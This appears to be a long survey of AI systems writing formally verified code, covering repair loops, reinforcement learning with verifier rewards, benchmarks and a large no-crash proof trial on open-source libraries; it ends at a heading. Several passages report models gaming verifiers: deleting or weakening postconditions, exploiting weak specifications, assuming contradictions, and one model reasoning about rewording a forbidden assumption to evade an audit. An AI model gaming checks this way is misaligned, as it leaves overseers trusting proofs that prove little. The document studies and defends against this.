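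Nobody edited or reviewed anything during the run, including the specifications. If an agent misread the manual, it could put the same mistake in the code and the specification, and the proof would still pass. The tests might miss the mistake too, because a language model also wrote them, and fuzzing for crashes would not catch an error such as a wrong sum. The guarantee also assumes that the extraction tool preserves the program's behaviour. For example, Rocq's integers have no size limit but become 64-bit integers in C++, so the translation is safe only if the values fit in 64 bits. A processor manual suits this method unusually well because it defines exactly what each instruction does.

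### Dafny as an intermediate language

A model can also write and verify its program in Dafny, then use Dafny's compiler to translate it into the language the user wants. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan's 2026 MIT thesis, lists C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python as target languages. Dafny then serves as an intermediate language, the role named in the title of a 2025 paper by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. The model needs to master only one verification language this way, and unlike Rocq, Dafny allows ordinary loops and variables that change. As with extraction, users have to trust that the program is translated correctly.

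Fang and Xiong repeated the RISC-V task with Dafny instead of Rocq. After 30 minutes the agent had written 2,070 lines but had not finished verifying them. When the solver timed out on a formula, it gave no useful information about why, so the agent tried a different condition and hit another timeout. A failed Rocq proof shows exactly which goal remains open, and Fang and Xiong conclude that this makes Rocq better suited to AI agents.

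One run with each tool is weak evidence for that. Every model that Zhao and colleagues tested did better in Dafny than in Lean, which is also a proof assistant. Both results could be right. In a short algorithm, the solver can do most of the proof, so Dafny leaves the model less to write. In a larger project, the solver is more likely to time out, and an open goal in a proof assistant is a much better starting point for repair than a timeout.

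### Adding proofs to existing Rust

Rewriting existing software in Dafny or Rocq would be a large job. Verus instead lets a model add specifications and proofs to Rust code. The compiler removes these annotations, so the program that runs is the original Rust.

Tan surveys several systems of this kind. AutoVerus drafts a proof, refines it using general tips and then debugs it using the verifier's messages. ExVerus tries to give the model a concrete counterexample, such as the array 7, 3, 7 with n = 2 in the search above. This is more useful than just reporting that a proof failed, because the model can look for an invariant that excludes the example. VeriStruct handles whole data structures by first planning how to describe their contents mathematically. It verified 128 of 129 functions, but it also wrote specifications, so this count depends on how demanding those specifications were.

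Existing code may be harder to prove correct than new code. Ma and colleagues trained models on both tasks in Dafny, using largely the same programs. Their best model verified 76.7% of programs when it had to add a proof to existing code, and 93.5% when it wrote the code as well. A model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove, though in this comparison it also had help from a second model. If existing code has a bug, there is no valid proof that it meets the intended specification, so the agent has to change the code, which may affect other software that depends on it.

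### Splitting a proof into subgoals

Long proofs are hard to repair as a whole, so some systems divide them. For linear search, an agent could split the main theorem into three lemmas:

- The invariant holds before the first pass.
- Each pass preserves the invariant.
- Whenever the program stops, the invariant implies the postcondition.

The agent can put `sorry` in place of the three proofs and have Lean check whether the lemmas together imply the theorem. If they do, it works on each lemma separately and can split a difficult one again. If a lemma is false or too hard, the agent goes back and tries a different split. The process is a search through a tree, with the theorem at the root and small provable statements at the ends of the branches.

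Tan built a scaffold along these lines for Lean. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work without retraining it. Tan's splits theorems and gives the model tools for looking up definitions, documentation and relevant lemmas. A progress evaluator stops attempts that aren't making progress, and a proof reviser reworks failed proofs. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, direct repair had a pass rate of 46.2%, while the full scaffold with the reviser reached 69.2% using the same model. These percentages are consistent with 6 and 9 successes out of 13, or 12 and 18 out of 26, so the gain may be only a few tasks.

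On VERINA, a larger collection of Lean programming tasks, splitting whole tasks and revising proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved problems. Tan considers the lookup tools and the progress evaluator the key additions and credits them with making the agent's attempts better and more efficient. In the Galois account, Claude Code also proved theorems better after gaining a tool that showed the state of a proof.

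The scaffold did much worse on a benchmark of 190 tasks that Tan made from proofs in a real cryptographic library. Results were weak even though the benchmark supplies many of the intermediate lemmas, up to 179 for a single task. Models can also learn to split theorems well. Tan describes Goedel-Code-Prover, which scores possible splits by how much progress they make and trains a small model on the successful ones.

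### Constrained generation

All these systems check a candidate after the model has written it. Constrained generation applies a rule while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability p(t). A constraint sets this probability to zero if no valid program could begin with the text so far followed by t, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one:

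p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens), if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

If the model has just written `while n <`, for example, the grammar rules out a closing bracket as the next token. Stricter constraints use types, which prevent a program from comparing a number with text. Fang and Xiong cite *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler and colleagues, 2025) as an example.

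This approach could help where many of a model's attempts fail because of syntax errors, as Gemini's did in Verus. In one of Tan's training runs, about 70% of the early attempts failed because the model did not put its answer in the required data format, which a constraint could have prevented. But a program with correct syntax and types can still return the wrong position. To enforce the third postcondition of linear search, the constraint would have to determine after every token whether the text so far can still be completed into a provable program. No procedure can do this for every specification, so constrained generation complements the verifier but can't replace it.

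### Training with the verifier as reward

Reinforcement learning, unlike repair and search, changes the model itself. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A verifier can supply these rewards automatically.

Both Tan and Ma and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

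Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the verifier and 0 for failing. If all the attempts fail, as often happens on hard tasks, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt needed only one more invariant to complete the proof.

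Ma and colleagues solve this by giving partial credit. They sort what the verifier must prove into categories such as postconditions, array bounds and termination. Nc is the number of proof obligations that the task has in category c, and ec is the number of failures that the verifier reports there. The score for the category is rc = max(0, Nc − ec) / Nc, and the overall score Ω is a weighted average over the categories:

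Ω = Σ wc rc / Σ wc

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have the largest weight, wc = 1. If a task has three postconditions and no other obligations, an attempt that fails one of them gets Ω = 2/3. The counts Nc are fixed before the attempt, so the model can't earn credit by adding easy obligations.

The next table shows how a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model performed on Dafny programs held back from training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate finished reference proofs.

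| Training | Proof added to given code | Code and proof together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference only when the model had to write code and proof together. Imitation made the model worse at both tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn from finished proofs what to try next when its current proof fails. In the main runs, the models became much more persistent after a failed submission.

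A second model, trained only to write proof annotations, assisted with the code-and-proof task and accounted for 4.8 points of the 93.5%. All the trained figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the saved version of each model that did best on the held-out programs. But the pass-or-fail runs had the same advantage, and it can hardly explain a gap of 22.5 points. Training only on Dafny also raised a model's score on code-and-proof tasks in Verus, a different language, from 17.2% to 36.6%. The general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% on the Dafny task without this training.

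Ma and colleagues also tested whether proofs help with ordinary bug fixing. For each issue in a real Python project, the model had to repair the project and, separately, write and prove a small program that captured the required behaviour. With the annotation model's help, the share of issues fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training. Without it, the share showed no clear upward trend. The proof covered only the small program, so only the project's tests checked the repair.

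### How rewards can favour weaker statements

A verifier's reward depends on the statement as well as the program. If a model deletes the third postcondition of linear search, it can replace the whole program with one line, `n := a.Length`, which always reports that the target is absent. Both remaining postconditions hold, so Dafny accepts the program.

A pass-or-fail reward can reinforce this trick, as a hypothetical group of eight attempts shows. Four attempts keep the full specification, and one of them succeeds. The other four delete the third postcondition, and all succeed. The average reward is 5/8, so each success has an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to about −3.1 for the attempts that keep the full specification and +3.1 for those that weaken it. Training therefore pushes the model towards deleting postconditions, even though nobody intended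 to reward that.

Ma and colleagues prevent this with an audit that can overrule the verifier. It compares the submitted specification with the original, and it looks for commands that make the verifier assume something without proof. The final score adds 2 to Ω for a fully verified program that passes the audit, subtracts 1 for a changed specification and subtracts 3 for an unproved assumption. In a task with three postconditions, this gives:

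| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 3 |
| Honest attempt with one postcondition unproved | 0.67 |
| Full proof of a weakened specification | at most 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| "Proof" that relies on a forbidden assumption | at most −2 |

If each honest failure in the invented group misses one postcondition, these scores still average 5/8. But the attempts that weakened the specification now score below the average, and the honest failures score slightly above it. In the actual Dafny runs, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start, depending on model size. By the end, the rate was close to zero for the largest model.

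A model can exploit a weak specification even when it gets no reward for changing it. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks and gave no reward for answers that changed the specification. The average reward, which included some credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify, rose from 0.022 to 0.581 on held-out tasks. Tan read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One specification, for a task based on a programming puzzle, required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model's program returned 0. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the program just called it. Five tasks are too few to show how common this was, but they show that the rise in reward overstates what the model learned about programming.

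Tan responded by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a wider pool of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the intended problem, and how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. A larger model then trained on them with up to four attempts per task, earning a reward of 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and so on. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

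The audit can reliably compare specifications because the correct text is known, but its search for forbidden assumptions depends on a complete list of the commands that allow them. Ma and colleagues describe a task whose specification no program could satisfy. The model identified the problem and used an unproved assumption to complete the proof, which the audit caught. The model's next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

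In secure program synthesis, the AI system also writes the specification, so there is no original to compare it with. A training reward would need another way to measure whether the specification is strong enough.

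## How well do models write verified code on benchmarks?

Most benchmarks avoid this difficulty by fixing the specification in advance and rejecting any answer that changes it. Their scores are still hard to compare because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. Of the seven earlier benchmarks that *P³* (2026) lists, three supply finished code and require only a proof, two require code and a proof, and two require the specification as well. Models have also improved so fast that most scores from 2025 are out of date.

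### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a set of 12,504 formal specifications (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus). The model is given a specification and its supporting definitions, and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. For most tasks, the model gets five attempts and receives the verifier's errors after each one. An answer passes if the verifier accepts it and a script finds no known trick in it, such as an instruction to assume something false.

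The benchmark became known for success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, and no single model did as well.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The same paper reports that scores on "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. This is an easier task from an older benchmark, DafnyBench, in which the model receives 782 programs with their specifications and only has to add the annotations Dafny needs. Claude 3 Opus alone scored 68% in June 2024, while the 96% again combines nine models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the gain between single models was 21 points.

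The gap between the three languages is also hard to interpret, because the tasks differed. Language models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another. In a sample of successful answers, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. For a later test in Lean, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept only 423 tasks, from three of the original sources, as a high-quality subset.

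### The same algorithms in three languages

Zhao and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by having experts write equivalent specifications of their 77 algorithms in all three languages. The model receives the specification and an English description, and writes the code and the proof. The verifier has to accept the answer, and then a second language model checks that the program uses the requested algorithm. This check matters because slow and fast sorting methods, for example, can both satisfy the same specification.

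With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash passed both checks on 40.3% of the algorithms in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, reached 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. Dafny was still the easiest language when the tasks were the same across languages, but Verus was easier than Lean only for Gemini.

Before the second check, Gemini's score in Dafny was 55.8%. In some of the answers the check rejected, Gemini had cheated, for instance by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. In others, it had proved the correctness of a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as union-find (a method for tracking which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. Such an answer is correct but slow, which is a much less serious failure for a supervisor than a false proof.

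These scores are well below the 67.5% that a single older model achieved in Dafny on the vericoding benchmark. Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks had inflated the earlier results. In many of those tasks, a model can prove each operation correct separately. Classical algorithms often depend on a property of the whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a search tree that stays balanced by colouring its nodes red or black and rearranging them. Proving that one rearrangement keeps neighbouring items in order is fairly easy, but proving that inserting an item leaves the same number of black nodes on every path down the tree is much harder. Models did worst on graph algorithms and advanced data structures, where such properties are common.

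### When the model also writes the specification

Two Lean benchmarks from 2025, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether models can write specifications as well as code and proofs. VERINA has 189 tasks, and its graders score code, specification and proof separately and in combination. In CLEVER's 161 tasks, the model first writes a specification that has to match a hidden one, then a program that provably satisfies it. In VERINA's first results, with one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but a successful proof for only 3.6%. Errors in the benchmark may have caused some failures, since Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic as reporting errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications.

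*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is larger and shows more clearly where models fail. It contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with a Rust solution, a Verus specification and a proof. The table gives the models' results for one attempt at each of four tasks.

| Task | Model receives | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | English description | Same inputs allowed as in the experts' version; correct outputs accepted and wrong ones rejected | 57.2% | 27.2% |
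| Code | English description | Program passes every test in time | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Proof | Specification and code | Verus accepts the proof, with specification and code unchanged | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| End to end | English description | All three parts pass | 6.8% | 3.6% |

On a subset of 687 LeetCode problems, the end-to-end rates were even lower, at 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Opus 4.7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) includes these figures in a comparison, and its own audit shows that a verifier may accept code while proving very little about it.

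End-to-end scores are so low mainly because a model must get the specification, code and proof right on the same problem. If GPT-5.5's successes on the separate tasks were independent, it would complete 0.572 × 0.975 × 0.138, or 7.7%, of the problems, close to the actual 6.8%. For Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives 3.3%, against an actual 3.6%. Both models do worst on proofs. With perfect proofs, GPT-5.5 would reach about 56% by the same calculation, and specifications would then be the main obstacle.

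It is easy to leave a condition out of a specification by mistake, because correct programs still pass without it. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification did not require each answer to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the positions −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues found the mistake by running the specification on deliberately wrong outputs, about 2,600 for a typical problem. This method exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, which people had already reviewed.

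Models also seem to work less well from formal specifications than from English. When GPT-5.5 was given the formal specification instead of the English description, its success rate fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. A common error was to copy types that exist only in Verus's logic into code that has to run. Xie and colleagues suggest that training data contains many programming problems in English but few specifications paired with code.

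### Models of late 2026

The proof scores were out of date within five months. Single-attempt scores had already understated what models could do with feedback. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 solved 48.5% with ten rounds of repair, compared with 20.5% in ten independent attempts.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems then in VeriContest. Its tool, Rust-Prover, translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean. A loop becomes a recursive function, and an arithmetic overflow becomes an explicit failure, so the proof has to show that no overflow occurs. Each specification becomes one or more theorems, 1,325 in all. An agent can submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions, but it cannot change the theorem or add assumptions.

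Opus 5.5 needed about 35 hours for the whole benchmark. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Harder problems took more time and money, but the model solved all of them.

The paper comes from Asymptotic, which makes Rust-Prover, and a careless translation could have made the theorems easier. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. Agents reviewed the others, though only a sample in some groups, and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. The company also tested Opus 5.5 in the benchmark's own Verus format on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which add between 527 and 1,777 lines to the code. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It might have seen the public Verus proofs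 during training, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

Cheaper models improved just as quickly. In a small sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher setting, costing about 50 cents per theorem at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 proved all ten at every setting.

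So writing the proof is no longer the bottleneck for short, self-contained programs with a good specification. The trial did not test whether these models also write better specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of the result will carry over to their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

### Proofs inside a large repository

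In a large project, a theorem usually depends on definitions and earlier results spread over many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. It excludes theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove alone. The model receives a theorem and its context and writes only the proof. It gets eight attempts, with up to three repairs of each, and succeeds if Lean accepts any of them.

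In one version of the test, the model received only the definitions and lemmas that the known proof needs. In the other, it received the whole repository, or as much as would fit, always including the relevant parts.

| Model | Relevant context only | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |

The extra material lowered Gemini's score by only about six points, and it failed on 59% of the theorems even when given the right lemmas, so most of the difficulty must lie in using them. An average theorem here depends, directly or indirectly, on 37.9 definitions and lemmas from its own project, compared with 3.0 in VERINA. Failure correlated more strongly with the length of the longest chain of dependencies than with the total number of dependencies. In a long chain, each definition makes sense only in terms of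 the one before, so the model may have to work through many definitions to interpret the theorem.

These models are from late 2025. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder test of newer models. It consists of 43 software projects converted into Lean repositories, with a total of 2,705 specifications. An agent receives the data types, the specifications, and each function's name and type. It has 90 minutes to write all the functions and prove all the specifications, and a repository counts only if it is complete.

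GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting completed 27 of the 43 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it failed to prove were concentrated in 16 repositories, nine of which had more than ten left to prove. If the failures had been scattered at random, GPT-5.5 would have completed almost no repositories, because a repository has 63 specifications on average (0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002).

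Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants. In the repositories that agents completed, helper lemmas made up about three-quarters of the proof text, and nearly every solution used some of them for several specifications. An agent that works on each specification separately never builds this shared library. When agents got stuck on a proof, they tended to keep working on it and rarely changed the code.

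Agents can sometimes prove more specifications when they are allowed to change the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents proved 201 when they had to use the original code. In 17 other cases, however, an agent completed a repository only when it was given the code, because having to write it made the task harder.

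Vero's published scores predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so they probably understate what the best models can do now. The difference between proving one specification and completing a repository is likely to matter for longer than the scores do, because a supervisor cannot rely on a program if even one important property is unproved.

### Tasks from ordinary software tests

Most programmers write no formal specifications, but some write property-based tests, which are close to specifications. The programmer states a general rule, for example that a sorting function returns the same items in order, and a tool tries the rule on random inputs. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 distinct property-based tests from 497 open-source Python repositories. AI agents managed to translate 2,623 of them into Lean, which produced 9,415 tasks because many tests have several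 versions. In each task, the model receives the function and the rule, stated as a theorem, and has to prove or disprove the theorem.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved, on average, 70% of 100 tasks labelled easy and 49% of 100 labelled hard. The code is much closer to everyday software than competition problems are, but it is unclear how well the Lean versions represent it. In 41% of the tasks, the agent didn't produce a working Lean version of the function, so the theorem is about a placeholder. Databases, clocks and network connections appear only as unknown functions, which rules out properties that depend on timing.

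*AutoSpec* (2026) criticises several earlier benchmarks for using language models to translate programs, because the models can change a program's meaning. It instead translates Rust into Lean mechanically, with a method related to Rust-Prover's. This ties the Lean programs more closely to the original code, but every programming language needs a separate translator.

### Does skill at proving mathematics carry over to software?

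AI systems learned to prove difficult mathematics before they could reliably verify software, and mathematics still has far more machine-checked proofs to learn from. If the skill carries over, progress in mathematics will also make verified software cheaper. There are four main reasons to doubt that it does:

- **The steps are different.** A mathematical proof may depend on one clever idea. A proof about software can need thousands of elementary steps, such as showing that a number fits in 64 bits or that a position exists in a list.
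- **The statements can be enormous.** A correctness theorem can rely on thousands of lines of definitions, as CompCert's does.
- **There are few reusable libraries.** Mathematicians who use Lean share a large library called Mathlib, while a verification project usually defines its own concepts. The competition problems in PutnamBench, a mathematics benchmark, depend on no project-specific definitions at all, according to Xin and colleagues.
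- **Specifications keep changing.** A theorem stays proved, but a change to a program can mean a lot of new work on its proofs, as the seL4 team found. Tan adds that people have to work out a program's specification alongside the program itself.

The most direct evidence comes from two mathematical provers that Xin and colleagues tested on software. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in Lean proofs, solved only 5.6% of the VeriSoftBench theorems, even when given only the relevant context. But it is a fairly small model, and it did not get the repair rounds that the general models had. Xin and colleagues say they can't tell why it did so badly.

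The other prover was Harmonic's Aristotle, which had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On 100 compatible theorems, Aristotle solved 69% and Gemini 3 Pro 65%. Both could use earlier lemmas from the same file, and without them Gemini's score fell to 41%. A difference of four theorems doesn't show that Aristotle is better, but a system built for mathematics at least matched the best general model on software. Goedel-Prover's failure is therefore weak evidence that mathematical skill in general doesn't transfer to software.

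Very large formalizations also count against the sceptical view. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed plan prepared by people for the 8-dimensional case, and from the original research paper for the 24-dimensional case. The formalization is longer than the main seL4 proofs, although line counts in different proof assistants are only roughly comparable.

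A proof of that length contains many elementary steps, and Gauss had to organise its own lemmas on top of what Mathlib provides. Agents failed at similar organisation in Vero's hardest repositories. So the sphere-packing work is good evidence against the first and third objections. It is weaker evidence against the other two, because the theorems are short and nobody will change them. Mathematicians had also found the proofs already, whereas a new program may contain a bug that makes its correctness theorem false.

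Models' lower scores in Lean than in Dafny could have more than one cause. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did worse in Lean because their training in it was mostly mathematical. But Lean also requires the model to write out reasoning that Dafny's solver finds automatically, which could produce the same gap. The VeriContest result shows that current models can prove short programs correct in Lean, but not whether they learned to do so from mathematics. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics only, then comparing it with the original on the same software tasks. Ma and colleagues found earlier that training in Dafny improved scores in Verus, but both are software verification languages, so this is a smaller step than transfer from mathematics to software.

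Vero bears most directly on the remaining dispute because its tasks require both large sets of definitions and shared lemmas. If models like Opus 5.5 complete its hardest repositories, the objection about libraries will be much weaker. The objection about changing specifications would remain, because Vero's specifications are fixed and Ye and colleagues leave maintaining verified code to future work. Vero also has almost no concurrent software, in which several processes run at once and a proof must cover every possible order of their steps.

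## Has AI-written proof worked on software people use?

Benchmarks such as Vero supply a specification with every task, but most libraries inside browsers, phones and servers have none, because their developers never planned to prove anything about them. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem reported a large trial on such libraries. Claude proved that 239 existing test programs, which call 123 open-source libraries, do not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about a thousand times the length of the main seL4 proofs.

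AI-written proof has worked on real libraries for one kind of property. How much protection it gives depends on exactly what the theorems cover.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The trial took its specifications from the libraries' existing tests. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continually fuzzes important open-source projects. Each project contributes one or more fuzz harnesses, short functions that receive a string of bytes and pass it to the library. The harness for an image library might try to decode the bytes as a picture. The fuzzer reports any input that crashes the harness.

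"Never crashes" is a stronger property than it sounds, because OSS-Fuzz builds contain sanitizers. These are checks the compiler inserts to stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined. In normal use, such faults often go unnoticed. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, for example, made servers send private memory to strangers without crashing. Some harnesses also check results. One for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it and crash on purpose if the result differs from the original, so proving that this harness never crashes also proves that compression loses no data.

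Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the trial turned a harness into a theorem:

1. The library and its harness go through a compiler, which produces a single executable file (a binary) for a RISC-V processor.
2. Theorem's software combines this binary with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. No person writes any part of the statement.
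3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement about the patched binary, and Claude proves that one.

If B is the binary, the statement is roughly:

For every input x and every environment e, if x is smaller than 64 MB, then Run(B, x, e) ends in a normal exit.

The environment e describes how Linux responds to the program's requests and where it places the program's data in memory. The proof has to cover every response and layout the model allows. The theorem also requires the run to end, which rules out infinite loops.

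The proof uses loop invariants to cover every possible input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. In machine code, these invariants describe processor registers and memory addresses instead of named variables. For example, an invariant might be that a certain register always holds an address inside the input buffer. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires regenerating the statement and proving it again.

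### Why the proofs are about RISC-V machine code

Most verification tools work on source code. A proof about source code requires trusting the compiler and defining the whole programming language mathematically. A binary's behaviour depends only on its instructions and the machine that runs them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the same method for verifying binaries therefore works for programs written in any language, and even for handwritten machine code.

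The drawback is that the proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

RISC-V's small, regular instruction set keeps the processor model simple. The trial made other simplifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the model covers programs that do one thing at a time, contain all the code they need in one file, and run within a fixed amount of memory. The binaries also used musl, a compact version of the standard C library.

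Few people run the libraries in this form. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most users have x86 or ARM processors and a different C library, glibc, which programs load when they start. The theorems therefore don't apply to the files on an ordinary laptop. They are still good evidence about those files, since most memory errors come from the source code, which is largely the same. But a different compiler or glibc could introduce an error.

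Leip works at the security firm Zellic, which began a project with the company V12 in September 2026 to prove theorems about x86 binaries. The routine that compares two pieces of text shows how much harder this is. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions with four jumps. In glibc on the x86 processor that Zellic chose, it has 316 highly optimised instructions with 45 jumps, and it runs before the program proper begins.

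By 30 October the project had published a proof about runs of one x86 program from launch to exit. The proof assumes one specific processor model and a kernel that never refuses memory requests, and it does not rule out a crash during start-up. So proofs about x86 binaries are possible, but nobody has shown that they are practical for a hundred libraries.

### What the trial found and fixed

Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs along the way. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, yet Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues report that other bugs appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers would probably never have found these, because they favour short inputs, which run faster.

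If the prover can change the program, it can make the proof easier by removing features. For example, it is easy to prove that an image decoder never crashes if it rejects every picture. To discourage this, the trial penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logged and audited every patch. A proof that a patch changes the result only for inputs that used to crash would show that the patch removed no useful feature.

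The figure of 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, and users are no safer until the maintainers accept the patch and release it. The published material includes the proofs for targets that needed no changes, which outsiders can check.

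Claude also proved a stronger kind of theorem in at least one case. According to OpenNET, it showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. Conformance requires the program to handle data correctly, which a no-crash theorem doesn't guarantee.

### A harness covers one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library, so the theorem covers only programs that make the same calls in the same way.

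They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data from a stream. The program opens the stream, reads from it as often as it likes and then closes it. Each read should return at most the data that remains. In simplified form, the reading function does this:

```
if length > capacity:
    length = capacity
copy length bytes, starting at position
position = position + length
```

The bug is in the second line, which limits the request to the capacity of the whole stream instead of the capacity minus the current position. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine and moves the position to 40. Only 24 bytes now remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function copies 40 bytes. The last 16 come from memory outside the stream.

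The harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the position is 0, so the amount of remaining data equals the capacity and the bug has no effect. The proof that this harness never crashes is valid, but any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which treat the input bytes as instructions for a sequence of library calls. One byte might determine whether the harness opens, reads or closes a stream, and the next might set the length of a read. Calling the functions in random order isn't enough, because a program that reads from a stream it never opened will crash through its own fault, not the library's. The harness therefore tracks which streams are open and skips any call that breaks the library's rules. Each input then represents one legitimate program, and a proof for all inputs covers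 all such programs. The harness has the same form as a fuzz harness, so the existing software can turn it into a theorem without being modified.

An AI agent extracts the rules from the library's code and documentation. It uses linear temporal logic to state rules about the order of calls, for instance that a closed stream can't be read until it is opened again. Lim and colleagues built harnesses for 29 libraries this way and checked them by hand. The theorems are harder to prove because the proof has to follow the library's state through call sequences of any length. The group has released these theorems as challenges for other researchers.

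The example is invented, so it can't show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug. A fuzzer using the same harness would also miss the bug, and the theorem is far stronger than any amount of fuzzing with that harness. The objection matters most for how people describe the result, because a library labeled "verified" may have a proof about only one way of calling it.

### Signal's encryption

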